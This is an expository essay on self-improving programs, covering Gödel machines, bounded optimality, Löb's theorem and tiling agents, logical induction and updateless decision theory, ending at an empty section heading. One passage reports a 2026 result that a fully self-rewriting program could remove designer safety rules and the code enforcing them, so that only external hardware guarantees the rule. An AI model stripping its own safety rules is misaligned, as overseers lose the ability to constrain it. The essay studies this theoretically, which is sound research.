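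### A fixed interpreter can run a self-rewriting program

Levin search, AIXItl and $M$ can run a great variety of programs without changing their own code. A fixed program can compute anything that a self-rewriting program can.

Suppose a program $R$ rewrites itself. We can store $R$'s code in memory and run it with an interpreter, a program that reads another program's instructions one at a time and carries them out. When an instruction overwrites part of $R$, the interpreter changes that part of memory and later reads the new instructions there. However thoroughly $R$ rewrites itself, it produces the same outputs as it would running directly on the machine, and the interpreter's code never changes.

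Ordinary computers work in a similar way. *Verifiable Computations with RAM-like Running Times* (2018) describes the standard model, in which a processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory and executes it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite all of its software, but a fixed rule in the hardware still determines how each state leads to the next.

The line between code and data therefore depends partly on how one describes the system. In the break-even example, someone who thinks of the solver as the program would say that it rewrote its code. Someone who thinks of the interpreter as the program would say that it edited a file. Either way, the 1,000 tasks take 7,000 seconds. (The description can matter if other agents read the computer's memory, as Omega does in Botworld.)

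The argument shows what a fixed program can compute, but not how long it takes. If an interpreter needs two steps for each of the solver's steps, the improved solver takes 10 seconds a task when interpreted, as long as the original took without an interpreter. No change to the solver can remove this overhead, because the interpreter is not part of the solver.

The argument also obscures an important difference between fixed programs. Hutter discusses two versions of Levin search that illustrate it, called SIMPLE and SEARCH. SIMPLE runs all programs from a numbered list, giving the first program every second step, the second program every second step of those left over, and so on. SEARCH divides the time more efficiently. But SEARCH is itself a program on SIMPLE's list, so SIMPLE is slower than SEARCH by at most a constant factor.

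If SEARCH is number 50 on the list, it gets one step in about $10^{15}$. SIMPLE contains the better method but always gives it the same tiny share of time, so it can't improve the way it searches. A different program, also fixed, could do so by keeping the list in memory and changing the shares when one method did well.

### Schmidhuber's case against hardwired search

Schmidhuber objects to methods that cannot improve their own search. In *Gödel Machines*, he calls them "hardwired" and says that people have to design better ones and prove that they are useful. For example, the first routine of Hutter's $M$ may find a proof that leads to a much faster program for multiplying matrices, but it will keep writing out proofs in order of length, even if there is a far better way to find them.

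Prompted by a remark from Peter van Emde Boas, Hutter pointed out that $M$ can't add itself to its own list of correct programs. People can see from the construction that $M$ always gives the right answer, but a proof of this within the formal system $M$ uses would also prove that the system is free of contradictions. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that about itself.

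Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, criticises universal methods for sweeping constant slowdowns "under the carpet". They leave open how an agent limited to, say, 10 trillion operations a second should use those operations. He addresses the large constants with the Gödel machine, which can in principle replace any part of its initial software, including its proof search.

Schmidhuber is right that a fixed search can waste enormous amounts of time even if it is optimal up to a constant. But it doesn't follow that the program must correct this itself, because human programmers could write the better theorem provers that Hutter hoped for. A self-rewriting program also has to start with some search method, and until that method finds the first useful rewrite, the program is as slow as a fixed one. Schmidhuber's initial proof search, too, is optimal only up to constants.

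*Driven by Compression Progress* also offers a different way to save time. Schmidhuber proposes that designers build curiosity into agents from the start by rewarding them for finding patterns they can learn. A universal learner would eventually discover for itself that exploring is useful, but this could take a huge amount of computation.

### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian gave Schmidhuber's question a precise form by asking which program would do best on a particular machine.

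They compare this standard with three others. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action at once, which no real machine can do in a complex environment. A "calculatively rational" agent eventually finds the action that would have been right when it started thinking, but a chess program of this kind may take $10^{50}$ times too long to choose its move. A third kind of agent works out the best way to spend its thinking time before each decision, but this is often harder than making the decision itself.

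Russell and Subramanian's alternative is "bounded optimality". Let $\mathcal{L}_M$ be the set of all programs that can run on machine $M$, and let $V(p,M,\mathbf{E})$ be the average value of running program $p$ on that machine in a class of environments $\mathbf{E}$. A bounded-optimal program is

$$p_{\text{opt}}:=\arg\max_{p\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(p,M,\mathbf{E})$$

This definition takes the maximum over programs, rather than over policies as AIXI's does, and $V$ includes the effects of slow computation. A chess program that runs out of time while searching for the perfect move loses the game and gets a low score.

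For example, an agent might have three procedures for choosing an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. A deadline arrives at a random moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent must then use the best procedure it has completed.

With unlimited time, the 7-second procedure would be the best choice. With the deadline, it finishes in time in only 30 per cent of cases, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure finishes in time in half of cases and is worth 0.25. Running the 2-second procedure first and then the 5-second one is also worth 0.25, and no other sequence is worth more.

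Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that sorts letters by their handwritten postcodes. The machine has to read each postcode before the next letter arrives. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence of neural networks performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

A bounded-optimal program can't gain by rewriting itself, for the same reason that AIXI can't. But here the argument also accounts for the time a program spends thinking, searching for a better version of itself and installing it.

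The best program for a particular machine might still need to change its own code as it runs. For example, a chess program with very little memory might overwrite its opening moves with instructions for the endgame. Russell and Subramanian suggest that an agent that learns may also have to concentrate on the near future and "rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete" if its machine is too small to hold one program that works well throughout.

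### Someone has to find it

The definition of bounded optimality does not identify the best program. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian admit they cannot name the best chess program for such a computer, although at least one exists.

They can find the best program only in simpler cases, such as choosing the order in which to run a given set of procedures. For these cases they also describe how to learn the procedures from experience. A learning algorithm finds a good procedure for each possible running time and estimates how well it performs. If each procedure is within 0.01 of the best possible and each estimate is off by at most 0.01, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.03. With enough training data, this holds with high probability.

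The learning algorithm in this scheme is outside the agent, which is only the program that sorts letters, so one program improves another. If we count the learning algorithm as part of the agent, then the agent improves itself. In either case, something has to find the program, and its computing time may also be limited.

Russell and Subramanian therefore define a looser standard, called asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, in sufficiently complex environments, it does at least as well on a machine that is faster by some constant factor as any other program does on the original machine. The guarantees for Levin search and AIXItl are similar, but AIXItl's factor is about $10^{30}$ for programs of only 100 bits, while here the factor can be small. For example, suppose the designer doesn't know when the deadline will come. The agent can run the best program for a 1-second deadline,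 then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and use its best result when the deadline arrives. On a machine four times as fast, this does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadline.

### Problems with no fastest program

Bounded optimality assumes that a best program exists. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another solves it much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. For instance, one can construct a problem where, for any program that takes $N$ steps, another takes at most about $\sqrt{N}$. If the first program needs a trillion steps on a large enough input, the second needs at most about a million, and a third at most about a thousand. Each further speedup may appear only on larger inputs.

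This seems to contradict Hutter's result that $M$ is at most about five times slower than the fastest program for any well-defined problem. It also seems to imply endless self-improvement.

There is no contradiction, because $M$'s speed is compared only with that of programs that have a proof of correctness. Suppose $M$ solves one of Blum's problems. By Blum's theorem, some other program $q$ needs at most about the square root of $M$'s time on large inputs. If $q$ had a proof of correctness, $M$ would eventually find that proof and be slower than $q$ by no more than a constant factor, plus a constant. But the ratio of $M$'s time to $q$'s grows beyond any constant as inputs get larger, so $q$ cannot have such a proof. Hutter concludes that his requirement of provability is essential.

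The same theorem limits programs that rewrite themselves. Schmidhuber cites it when he admits that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. A program that tested its rewrites instead of proving them might adopt $q$, but no finite number of tests could show that $q$ is correct on every input.

Hutter points out that Blum's series of improvements is incomputable, so no program could follow all of it anyway. The programs in the series also get longer and longer, so a real computer that kept improving itself this way would eventually run out of memory. Only finitely many programs fit in that memory, and for any given set of tasks, at least one of them does best.

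## How does a Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself?

A better program can help a computer with limited time, but searching for one takes time away from the computer's tasks. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, works on its tasks while searching for a change to its own code and a proof that making the change is better than carrying on as before. It rewrites itself only if it finds such a proof. The machine is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

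### The solver, the searcher and the axioms

The machine starts with a program whose two main parts run in parallel. The solver interacts with the outside world and can be quite ordinary. In *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, Schmidhuber suggests Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how much reward each action leads to. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the whole program, including the proof searcher itself.

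A typical goal for the machine is to maximise

$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=time}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is everything in the machine's memory, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $T$ is the last step of the machine's life. $E_\mu$ is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities $\mu$ that govern the environment. AIXI also adds up future rewards, but each of its time steps is a cycle of action and percept. In this formula, each step is one elementary operation of the hardware, so a program that computes for a million steps before it acts has used a million steps of the machine's life.

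The searcher begins with a list of axioms, statements that it may use without proof. They describe the hardware, the costs and rewards, the environment, the machine's initial contents and its utility function, and they include ordinary mathematics and probability theory. One axiom might be that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is 11. The axioms about the environment can be very weak, such as an assumption that its probabilities are computable, or strong enough to predict everything that will happen.

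The initial contents include the machine's own program, with its axioms. The program can describe itself fully by including instructions for reconstructing its own code, as programs that print themselves do. This avoids an endless series of descriptions, each containing another.

Hutter's algorithm $M$ and AIXItl write out all possible proofs in order of length. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries "proof techniques", which are programs that write proofs, so a short technique can produce a long proof. A technique builds its proof from axioms and rules of logic, and no instruction lets it insert an unjustified line. It can also read the machine's memory and record what it finds as a theorem, such as "bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555". Proofs can therefore use the machine's observations as well as the axioms its designers supplied.

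### What the machine has to prove

A proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite, a program that Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. The machine runs it only after proving a "target theorem" of the form

$$u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)]\;>\;u[s(t_1)\oplus(switchbit(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)]$$

The switchbit is a single bit of memory, and the symbol $\oplus$ means everything else in memory stays the same. If the bit is 1 at time $t_1$, the candidate replaces the present program, which otherwise keeps running. The theorem is therefore that the expected reward from time $t_1$ onwards is higher if the machine switches than if it doesn't.

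The time $t_1$ must be in the future, because checking and switching take time. Suppose a proof concerns step 9,000,000, but the machine completes it at step 8,999,990 and needs 50 steps to set the bit. It is then too late to switch, so the machine needs a proof about a later step. If there is enough time, the machine sets the bit, waits until $t_1$ has passed and starts the candidate, which may then overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

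The rewrite can be small. The machine might only change how it divides its time between solver and searcher, or make the solver run experiments to learn more about its surroundings. It could also improve its hardware. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a life of 100 years that spends 10 of them building a faster computer. If it received no reward during those 10 years, it would gain overall only if the new computer raised its rate of reward by more than about 11 per cent. The machine might also delete its proof searcher and become stupid, if the best possible life consisted of pressing one button as fast as possible.

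A Gödel machine can replace its utility function, but only after proving that the change is better according to its current one. The realistic agent studied by Everitt and colleagues likewise judges such changes by its current utility function, but a Gödel machine can also gain from faster code.

### Why it does not settle for any improvement

According to Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if the axioms are consistent and the machine switches because it has proved a target theorem, then starting the candidate has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative later. This addresses the worry that the machine will miss a larger improvement by accepting a small one as soon as it has a proof.

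The proof uses the fact that if the switchbit is 0, the present program keeps running, including its proof searcher. The right-hand side of the target theorem therefore already accounts for every rewrite the searcher would later find and the time it would take to find it. If waiting for one of these rewrites were worth more than switching now, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it.

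The global optimality theorem adds little to the target theorem. Proving a target theorem is the hard part, because the proof has to cover whatever the searcher might do if it continued. The machine does not have to calculate the utility of rewriting itself or of continuing the search, only to show which is higher. This is easier for some rewrites, such as Schmidhuber's example of a change that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. If the rest of the program stays the same, the new searcher should find whatever the old one would have found, but sooner.

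The comparison also covers later rewrites. A rewrite that led to a harmful one would have a low utility from the start, so the machine needs no separate supervisor to check how it changes its way of changing itself. (Proving this about a successor that will rely on its own proofs raises a further problem, connected with a result called Löb's theorem.)

Schmidhuber also describes a version with "≥" in place of ">", so that the machine makes any change that provably does no harm. He illustrates it with an agent that finds its fridge empty at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The agent has no time to plan the best route, but it can prove that it should leave now and work out the details on the way.

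### An example with 8,000 seconds left

Suppose a Gödel machine has 8,000 seconds left to run and gets a reward of 1 for each task it completes. It finds a rewrite that would let it complete a task every 5 seconds, or 1,600 tasks in the time left. If it searched for another 4,000 seconds, it would find a rewrite that takes only 4 seconds per task, but the remaining 4,000 seconds would be enough for only 1,000 tasks. The machine switches to the first rewrite immediately if it can prove that doing so would earn more reward than continuing to search.

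This leaves out any tasks the old solver completes during the search. If it completed one every 20 seconds, waiting would add 200 tasks, for a total of 1,200, which is still less than 1,600.

The result depends on how long the machine takes to find the better program. If it needed 1,000 seconds, it would have 7,000 seconds left and could complete 1,750 tasks. The target theorem for the 5-second program would then be false, and a machine with correct axioms would keep searching.

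Even without a proof that the 4-second program exists, it would be enough for the machine to prove that no program can solve a task in less than 4 seconds and that the searcher will not find another rewrite within the next 3,000 seconds. Waiting would then bring at most 1,250 tasks, plus the 150 the old solver might complete. Even limits like these may be hard to prove, because they concern the results of a search the machine has not yet run.

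The global optimality theorem shows only that switching is better than continuing with the searcher the machine has, so "globally optimal" does not mean that the machine ends up with the best program for its hardware. Another searcher might have tried its proof techniques in a different order and found the 4-second program first. A programmer who already had that program could have installed it at the start, and the machine would have completed 2,000 tasks. That program would be closer to bounded optimality, the standard that Russell and Subramanian proposed.

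The guarantee is also relative to the axioms, which in practice need to be true as well as consistent, since consistent axioms can still misdescribe the computer or the world. If the axioms implied that tasks would keep arriving for 8,000 seconds, but the tasks stopped after 10, the machine could prove that a lengthy rewrite was worthwhile and gain nothing from it.

### AIXItl as the starting program

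The initial solver can be any program, and Schmidhuber mentions AIXItl as one possibility. Hutter, who worked in Schmidhuber's laboratory when the Gödel machine was developed, discussed the same combination on the Lex Fridman Podcast. AIXI itself is incomputable, so it cannot be the initial solver. AIXItl is computable, so a Gödel machine could start with it and replace it with a series of provably faster versions.

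Hutter described a machine that looks for programs that provably give the same answers as the original program, but faster. Schmidhuber's target theorem is less strict because it allows the new program to behave quite differently if this brings more reward. A Gödel machine could therefore abandon AIXItl's choices altogether.

Schmidhuber gives an example in which a Gödel machine running AIXItl should rewrite itself. Before AIXItl takes its first action, it has to check an enormous number of possible proofs. Suppose the machine runs for one day, and pressing a lever once a second would earn a reward of 1 each time. AIXItl would still be checking proofs when the day ended and would earn nothing, while a simple lever-pressing program could earn up to 86,400. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that the machine should interrupt AIXItl and press the lever.

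But the designers have almost given the machine the answer. Their axioms include the fact that the lever brings reward, which AIXItl would have had to learn. The example shows that AIXItl can be a poor use of limited time, but it doesn't show that a Gödel machine could find a faster general method when its designers know little about the environment.

Hutter doubted this, saying that the Gödel machine could make the calculation faster "in theory, but probably not provably". If he is right, the machine would keep running AIXItl even if a much faster program were available. Neither Hutter's remark nor Schmidhuber's example shows how many useful speed-ups of AIXItl have proofs short enough to find.

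### Orseau's objections

In the MIRI interview, Orseau called the Gödel machine a very nice design but raised two objections. The first was that nobody had formalised it fully enough to tell whether it works, or how. This seems fair, at least for anyone who wants to build the machine. Schmidhuber's paper specifies the instructions for building proofs and gives sample axioms, but deliberately omits a complete list of axioms. It also leaves open which useful theorems designers should include from the start so that a practical machine would not have to prove them all from scratch.

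His other objection was the time needed to prove theorems. Levin search only has to run each candidate program, while a Gödel machine also has to search for a proof about each one. Orseau suggested, very roughly, that this turns an exponential search, where each extra bit doubles the time, into a double-exponential one, where each extra bit squares it.

The increase may be smaller than that, because one proof technique can generate both the rewrite and its proof. Suppose a useful rewrite takes 20 bits to specify and its proof another 40. There are about a million possible 20-bit rewrites and about $10^{18}$ combinations of rewrite and proof. A computer that went through a billion a second would finish the rewrites in about a thousandth of a second and the combinations in about 37 years. The increase is double-exponential only if the number of bits needed to specify the proof grows exponentially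 with the length of the rewrite.

Schmidhuber gives a reason for relying on proofs despite their drawbacks. Levin search needs answers that are quick to check, but a machine that tested one strategy until the end of its life would have no time to test another. A proof can establish in advance that one strategy is better, and checking a finished proof takes little time.

Orseau suggested limiting the machine to simpler proofs. It could use a model of the world to simulate a fixed number of steps after a rewrite. This calculation always ends, and its result is easier to check. But Orseau observed that a machine that predicts its future with a model and picks the option with the best result begins to look like an approximation of AIXI.

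### Useful rewrites that have no proof

A useful rewrite may have no proof because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem as well as Blum's speed-up theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, however much computing power is available. A real machine would also miss rewrites whose proofs were too long to find in time.

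Schmidhuber replies that people would be no better off, because without a proof they could not do much either. This is not very convincing. Programmers often replace code with a faster version because it has passed many tests, although nobody has proved that it always works. They sometimes make mistakes, but they also make improvements that a Gödel machine would have to reject. (Practical self-improving systems usually rely on tests for this reason.)

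The machine has to prove only that a rewrite is better on average. Suppose it would complete an average of 100 more tasks with its current code, and a rewrite has a 90 per cent chance of raising this to 200 and a 10 per cent chance of destroying the machine. The average after the rewrite is 180, so the machine would switch if it could prove that these probabilities were correct. Test results could contribute to such a proof, because the machine can record its observations as theorems. It would still need axioms that connect past results with future ones, and a rewrite that is better on average could still go wrong.

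Schmidhuber also replies to an objection based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide every interesting question about what programs compute. The theorem concerns a program's behaviour on infinitely many inputs, while a real machine will encounter only a finite number in its lifetime. This weakens the objection, but a finite number can still be far too many to check.

### Attempts to build one

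Nobody has yet built a complete Gödel machine. *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) addresses how to build one. Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described the state of the work in an interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013).

Steunebrink split the machine into a Solver, a Searcher and a Scheduler that divides time between them. He wrote a system called Sleight to experiment with self-modifying programs. Its main component is a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. Code running in Sleight can inspect and change its own instructions, its stored values and the record of what it is currently doing. A program can easily cripple itself this way, but it can't crash the virtual machine.

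Steunebrink also wanted a program to choose when to inspect itself. A machine that could adjust its code only at 2 a.m. each night would have full access to itself but little control over when to use it. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and can stop between any two of them. On an ordinary desktop computer of the time, this gave it about 50 million chances to inspect itself every second. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

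Finding the proofs remained an unsolved problem. Work continued on describing Sleight's rules inside a program running in Sleight, so that the Searcher could reason about the effects of its code. Löb's theorem was a possible obstacle. Existing theorem provers might also be unsuitable, because automated reasoning usually assumes that the facts stay the same while the program reasons about them. A Gödel machine has to reason about code that is running at that moment, including the theorem prover.

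Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that he was "not too optimistic" about simply starting a Gödel machine and waiting for it to transform the world. He thought people might have to teach, test and correct AI systems much as they raise children. So he was hedging his bets, he said, by also working on AERA, a system he and his colleagues designed to grow from a small initial program.

### A claim of equivalence in 2026

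In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that lasting self-improvement requires introspection, by which they mean a program's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation. They also claim that a certain kind of introspective program is equivalent to a Gödel machine.

The construction uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene. He proved that for any computable procedure that turns every program into another, some program behaves exactly like the program the procedure turns it into. For example, if the procedure turns every program into one that prints the original program's code, then some program prints its own code.

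Zhang and colleagues choose a procedure that simulates a program for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and produces a modified program. By Kleene's theorem, some program applies this procedure to its own code. The modified program runs next and can repeat the process.

They prove that such a program can turn itself into any other program in a finite number of rewrites. But the proof lets the program accept every change, even one that makes it useless, so it doesn't show that the rewrites will be improvements. They also use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can always tell which programs meet a given standard of performance. That result assumes that performance depends only on what a program computes and not on how fast, so it doesn't cover the speed-ups that give a Gödel machine much of its reason to rewrite itself.

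The equivalence does not hold for introspective programs in general. Zhang and colleagues take an introspective program and replace the part that evaluates changes with one that checks proofs of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and the part that proposes changes with his proof searcher. They also add a Gödel machine's axioms and utility function. They prove that the resulting program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine, in the same order, and responds to the environment in the same way between rewrites.

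This result is much narrower than "equivalence" suggests, because the program was given all the parts of a Gödel machine that decide when to rewrite. The proof also matches the two systems by simulated steps and does not count the extra time simulation takes, which could reduce the reward on a real computer. The global optimality theorem carries over to the new program, but it still requires consistent axioms and a utility function that can be expressed formally.

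The paper's main claim is a conjecture, the "introspection threshold", that a system can sustain recursive self-modification without human help only if it starts with this kind of introspective program. The theorem closest to this conjecture applies to a finite program that can change any part of its code in any way without receiving a copy of that code from outside. Such a program must contain a description of itself from which it can reconstruct the whole. The theorem does not cover a program that changes only some of its parts, though such a program might still improve considerably. Zhang and colleagues also judge that current language models fall short of the threshold, but they say this does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

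They also show that if a program can rewrite all of its code, then for any safety rule its designers put there, some series of rewrites would remove the rule and any code that enforces it. The program might never choose such a series. A Gödel machine, for example, would first need a proof that removing the rule was worthwhile. But its axioms and proof checker are also in memory that it can rewrite, so only something outside the program's control, such as separate hardware, could guarantee that the rule stayed in place.

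## How can a program trust a successor it cannot fully predict?

A chess program that designs a stronger chess program cannot predict which moves the new one will play. If it could, it would already play equally well. It may still predict that the new program will win more games, but it has to base this prediction on how the new program chooses its moves. A self-improving program faces the same task whenever it evaluates a smarter successor.

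*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. Each new agent can then approve the next, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward version fails for agents that act on proofs, because of a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

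Let $T$ be a formal theory, a fixed list of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write $T\vdash\varphi$ for "$T$ proves the statement $\varphi$", and let $\Box\varphi$ be the statement, inside $T$, that such a proof exists. Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if}\quad T\vdash(\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi),\quad\text{then}\quad T\vdash\varphi$$

In words, $T$ can prove "if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$ is true" only when it can prove $\varphi$ anyway. This is surprising because anyone who relies on $T$ assumes that whatever $T$ proves is true.

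The proof uses a statement $L$ that amounts to "if $L$ has a proof, then $\varphi$". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a statement.

1. Suppose $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ can also prove that $L$ has a proof, by checking it. Together with $L$ itself, this gives $\varphi$. So any proof of $L$ leads to a proof of $\varphi$.
2. $T$ can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves $\Box L\rightarrow\Box\varphi$.
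3. By assumption, $T$ proves $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$. It therefore proves $\Box L\rightarrow\varphi$, which is $L$.
4. Since $T$ proves $L$, it also proves $\varphi$, by step 1.

If $\varphi$ is a falsehood such as $0=1$, then $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ means that $T$ is consistent. Löb's theorem then gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which prevents Hutter's algorithm $M$ from adding itself to its own list of correct programs.

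### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam, and its goal $G$ is to keep the valley dry. It takes an action only after proving in the theory $T$ that the action achieves $G$. It considers handing control to a faster successor that follows the same rule, also using proofs in $T$. Handing over control is itself an action, so the program must first prove in $T$ that doing so achieves $G$.

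1. The program reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action $c$ only if $T$ proves $c\rightarrow G$.
2. Whatever $c$ turns out to be, it follows that $\Box(c\rightarrow G)$.
3. To conclude that the valley will stay dry, the program needs $\Box(c\rightarrow G)\rightarrow(c\rightarrow G)$ for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove this for a particular $c$ only if it already proves $c\rightarrow G$.

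The program would therefore have to prove in advance that every action available to the successor keeps the valley dry, including opening all the gates during a flood. If $T$ proved that, the rule would no longer stop either program from opening them. If $T$ is sound, the successor is as safe as the program, but the program cannot prove in $T$ that $T$ is sound.

Limits on memory and speed do not by themselves remove the obstacle, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for programs that can search only proofs of limited length.

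A program can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Given a theory $T_0$, $T_1$ is $T_0$ with extra axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, $T_2$ extends $T_1$ in the same way, and so on. A program that uses $T_{100}$ can carry out step 3 for a successor that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$. After 100 rewrites, the program uses $T_0$ and cannot approve another successor of this kind.

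A program that started with $T_n$ for $n=10^{12}$ and rewrote itself every second would take more than 30,000 years to reach the end, $T_0$. But every successor would be weaker in one respect than the program that built it, which is an odd requirement for self-improvement. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical ways around the obstacle, though they thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

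### Too much trust

Problems can arise if designers simply let each agent assume that its successor's proofs are correct. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed this in 2014, in the study of embedded agents that MIRI announced that year.

Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. Each day it may leave the task to the next day's version if it can prove that some later version will press the button. Monday's version reasons that Tuesday's will either press the button or prove that a later version will. If Tuesday's proofs are always correct, some version will press the button either way, so Monday's version does nothing. Tuesday's version reasons in the same way about Wednesday's, and no version ever presses the button. A deadline would prevent this, because the last version could not leave the task to a later one.

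Fallenstein and Soares concluded that naive designs either reason incorrectly in this way or fail to approve even obviously safe rewrites. They argued that both problems matter beyond their own model.

The 2015 paper *Vingean Reflection* adds that the usual theory of expected utility doesn't help, because it assumes that an agent can work out the consequences of each option. To evaluate building a smarter successor, the agent would have to work out what the successor will do. The paper names the problem after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had observed that an author cannot write a character much cleverer than himself.

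### Can a Gödel machine avoid the obstacle?

Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle to building a Gödel machine, but whether it is one depends on the rewrite. Schmidhuber's target theorem compares two expected rewards and includes no claim about whether the successor's proofs are sound. If the new program only presses a lever once a second, the machine can work out exactly what that program will do, so Löb's theorem does not matter.

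The machine may also be able to approve a faster solver if it leaves the proof searcher unchanged. It still couldn't predict which rewrites the searcher will find later. But if it can show that those rewrites will be the same whether or not it switches solvers, and that they don't affect which option is better, it doesn't have to prove that the rewrites are good.

The difficulty returns when a rewrite is meant to improve the proof search itself. The new searcher might find rewrites that the old one would have missed, and the machine cannot predict which. It would have to infer that these rewrites will raise the reward from the fact that the new searcher will have proved that they do, and Löb's theorem blocks this inference. Proving facts about consequences therefore helps a Gödel machine trust successors whose behaviour it can work out or closely compare with its own, but not a successor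 whose main advantage is better judgement about rewrites.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

People rarely prove that their future judgement will be correct. They expect to know more tomorrow than today, and they allow for some mistakes. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues described logical induction, a computable method of reasoning that treats its own later beliefs in a similar way.

A logical inductor gives probabilities to mathematical statements before it has had time to prove or refute them. For example, it might give a probability of 10 per cent to the claim that the trillionth digit of π is 7. One can treat this as a price of 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking a limited amount. Probability theorists often set a stricter standard,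 that nobody can construct a set of bets that is certain to take an agent's money. That is too strict for a reasoner with limited time, because someone who had already calculated the digit could easily profit from betting against it.

This requirement implies a kind of self-trust. If a logical inductor assumes that it will later give a statement a probability above 80 per cent, its present probability for the statement under that assumption is also at least about 80 per cent. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the inductor trusts only that its later probabilities will be roughly right, not that everything it will believe is true. However, the guarantee applies in the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow to use.

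Logical induction also covers only beliefs, but a program that rewrites itself has to make decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has not yet had time to compute. They therefore begin with agents that have ordinary probabilities and ask when such an agent would choose to change itself.

### Agents with no wish to change

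In their terms, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance. Many agents that maximise expected utility fail this test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so an agent that considers only its present situation refuses. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, while one that would refuse can expect nothing. An agent that would refuse therefore gains by rewriting itself before the toss so that it will pay, even if its beliefs are accurate and it has unlimited time to think.

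*Updateless decision theory*, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the reason for this rewrite. In every situation, an updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so it pays the $10.

In one version of the theory, an agent chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that utility depends only on how the agent behaves. If one policy has a robot alter its own circuits with a soldering iron, another could have it pretend to use the iron and then behave as the altered robot would have. By assumption, the two policies are equally good. Omega's trade in Botworld breaks this assumption because Omega rewards the contents of a robot's memory.

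This is close to the argument that AIXI gains nothing from a rewrite, and Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying as an account of trust. One calculation fixes every choice, so no version of the agent has to rely on another. AIXI never faces the problem of trust for the same reason. Its formula assumes that it will make every later choice itself, with unlimited time to work each one out.

In an earlier version of updateless decision theory, the agent chooses one action at a time and may be uncertain about its other choices. This is more realistic, but it can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it is 70 per cent sure that its other choice is red, then red has an expected value of $3.50 and green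 $3, so it chooses red. An agent that knew about this weakness would have a reason to rewrite itself to choose both actions together.

Demski and colleagues rule out such traps by assumption and prove a second theorem, that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume, among other things, that the agent knows it will follow its decision rule later but does not know which actions the rule will select. They also assume that each possible rewrite can change only one later choice and cannot force a further rewrite. Finally, the agent must expect the best action it will find later to be at least as valuable as if it already knew which action that was.

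The assumption about value is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call their results mathematical sketches and only conjecture that a version would hold for an agent that reasons by logical induction.

Their theorems also concern stability, while self-improvement requires an agent to prefer a successor that differs from itself. An agent that is content with its present decision rule may have no reason to corrupt it, but this gives the agent no basis for choosing which of two faster programs to install.

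### Replacing proof with tests

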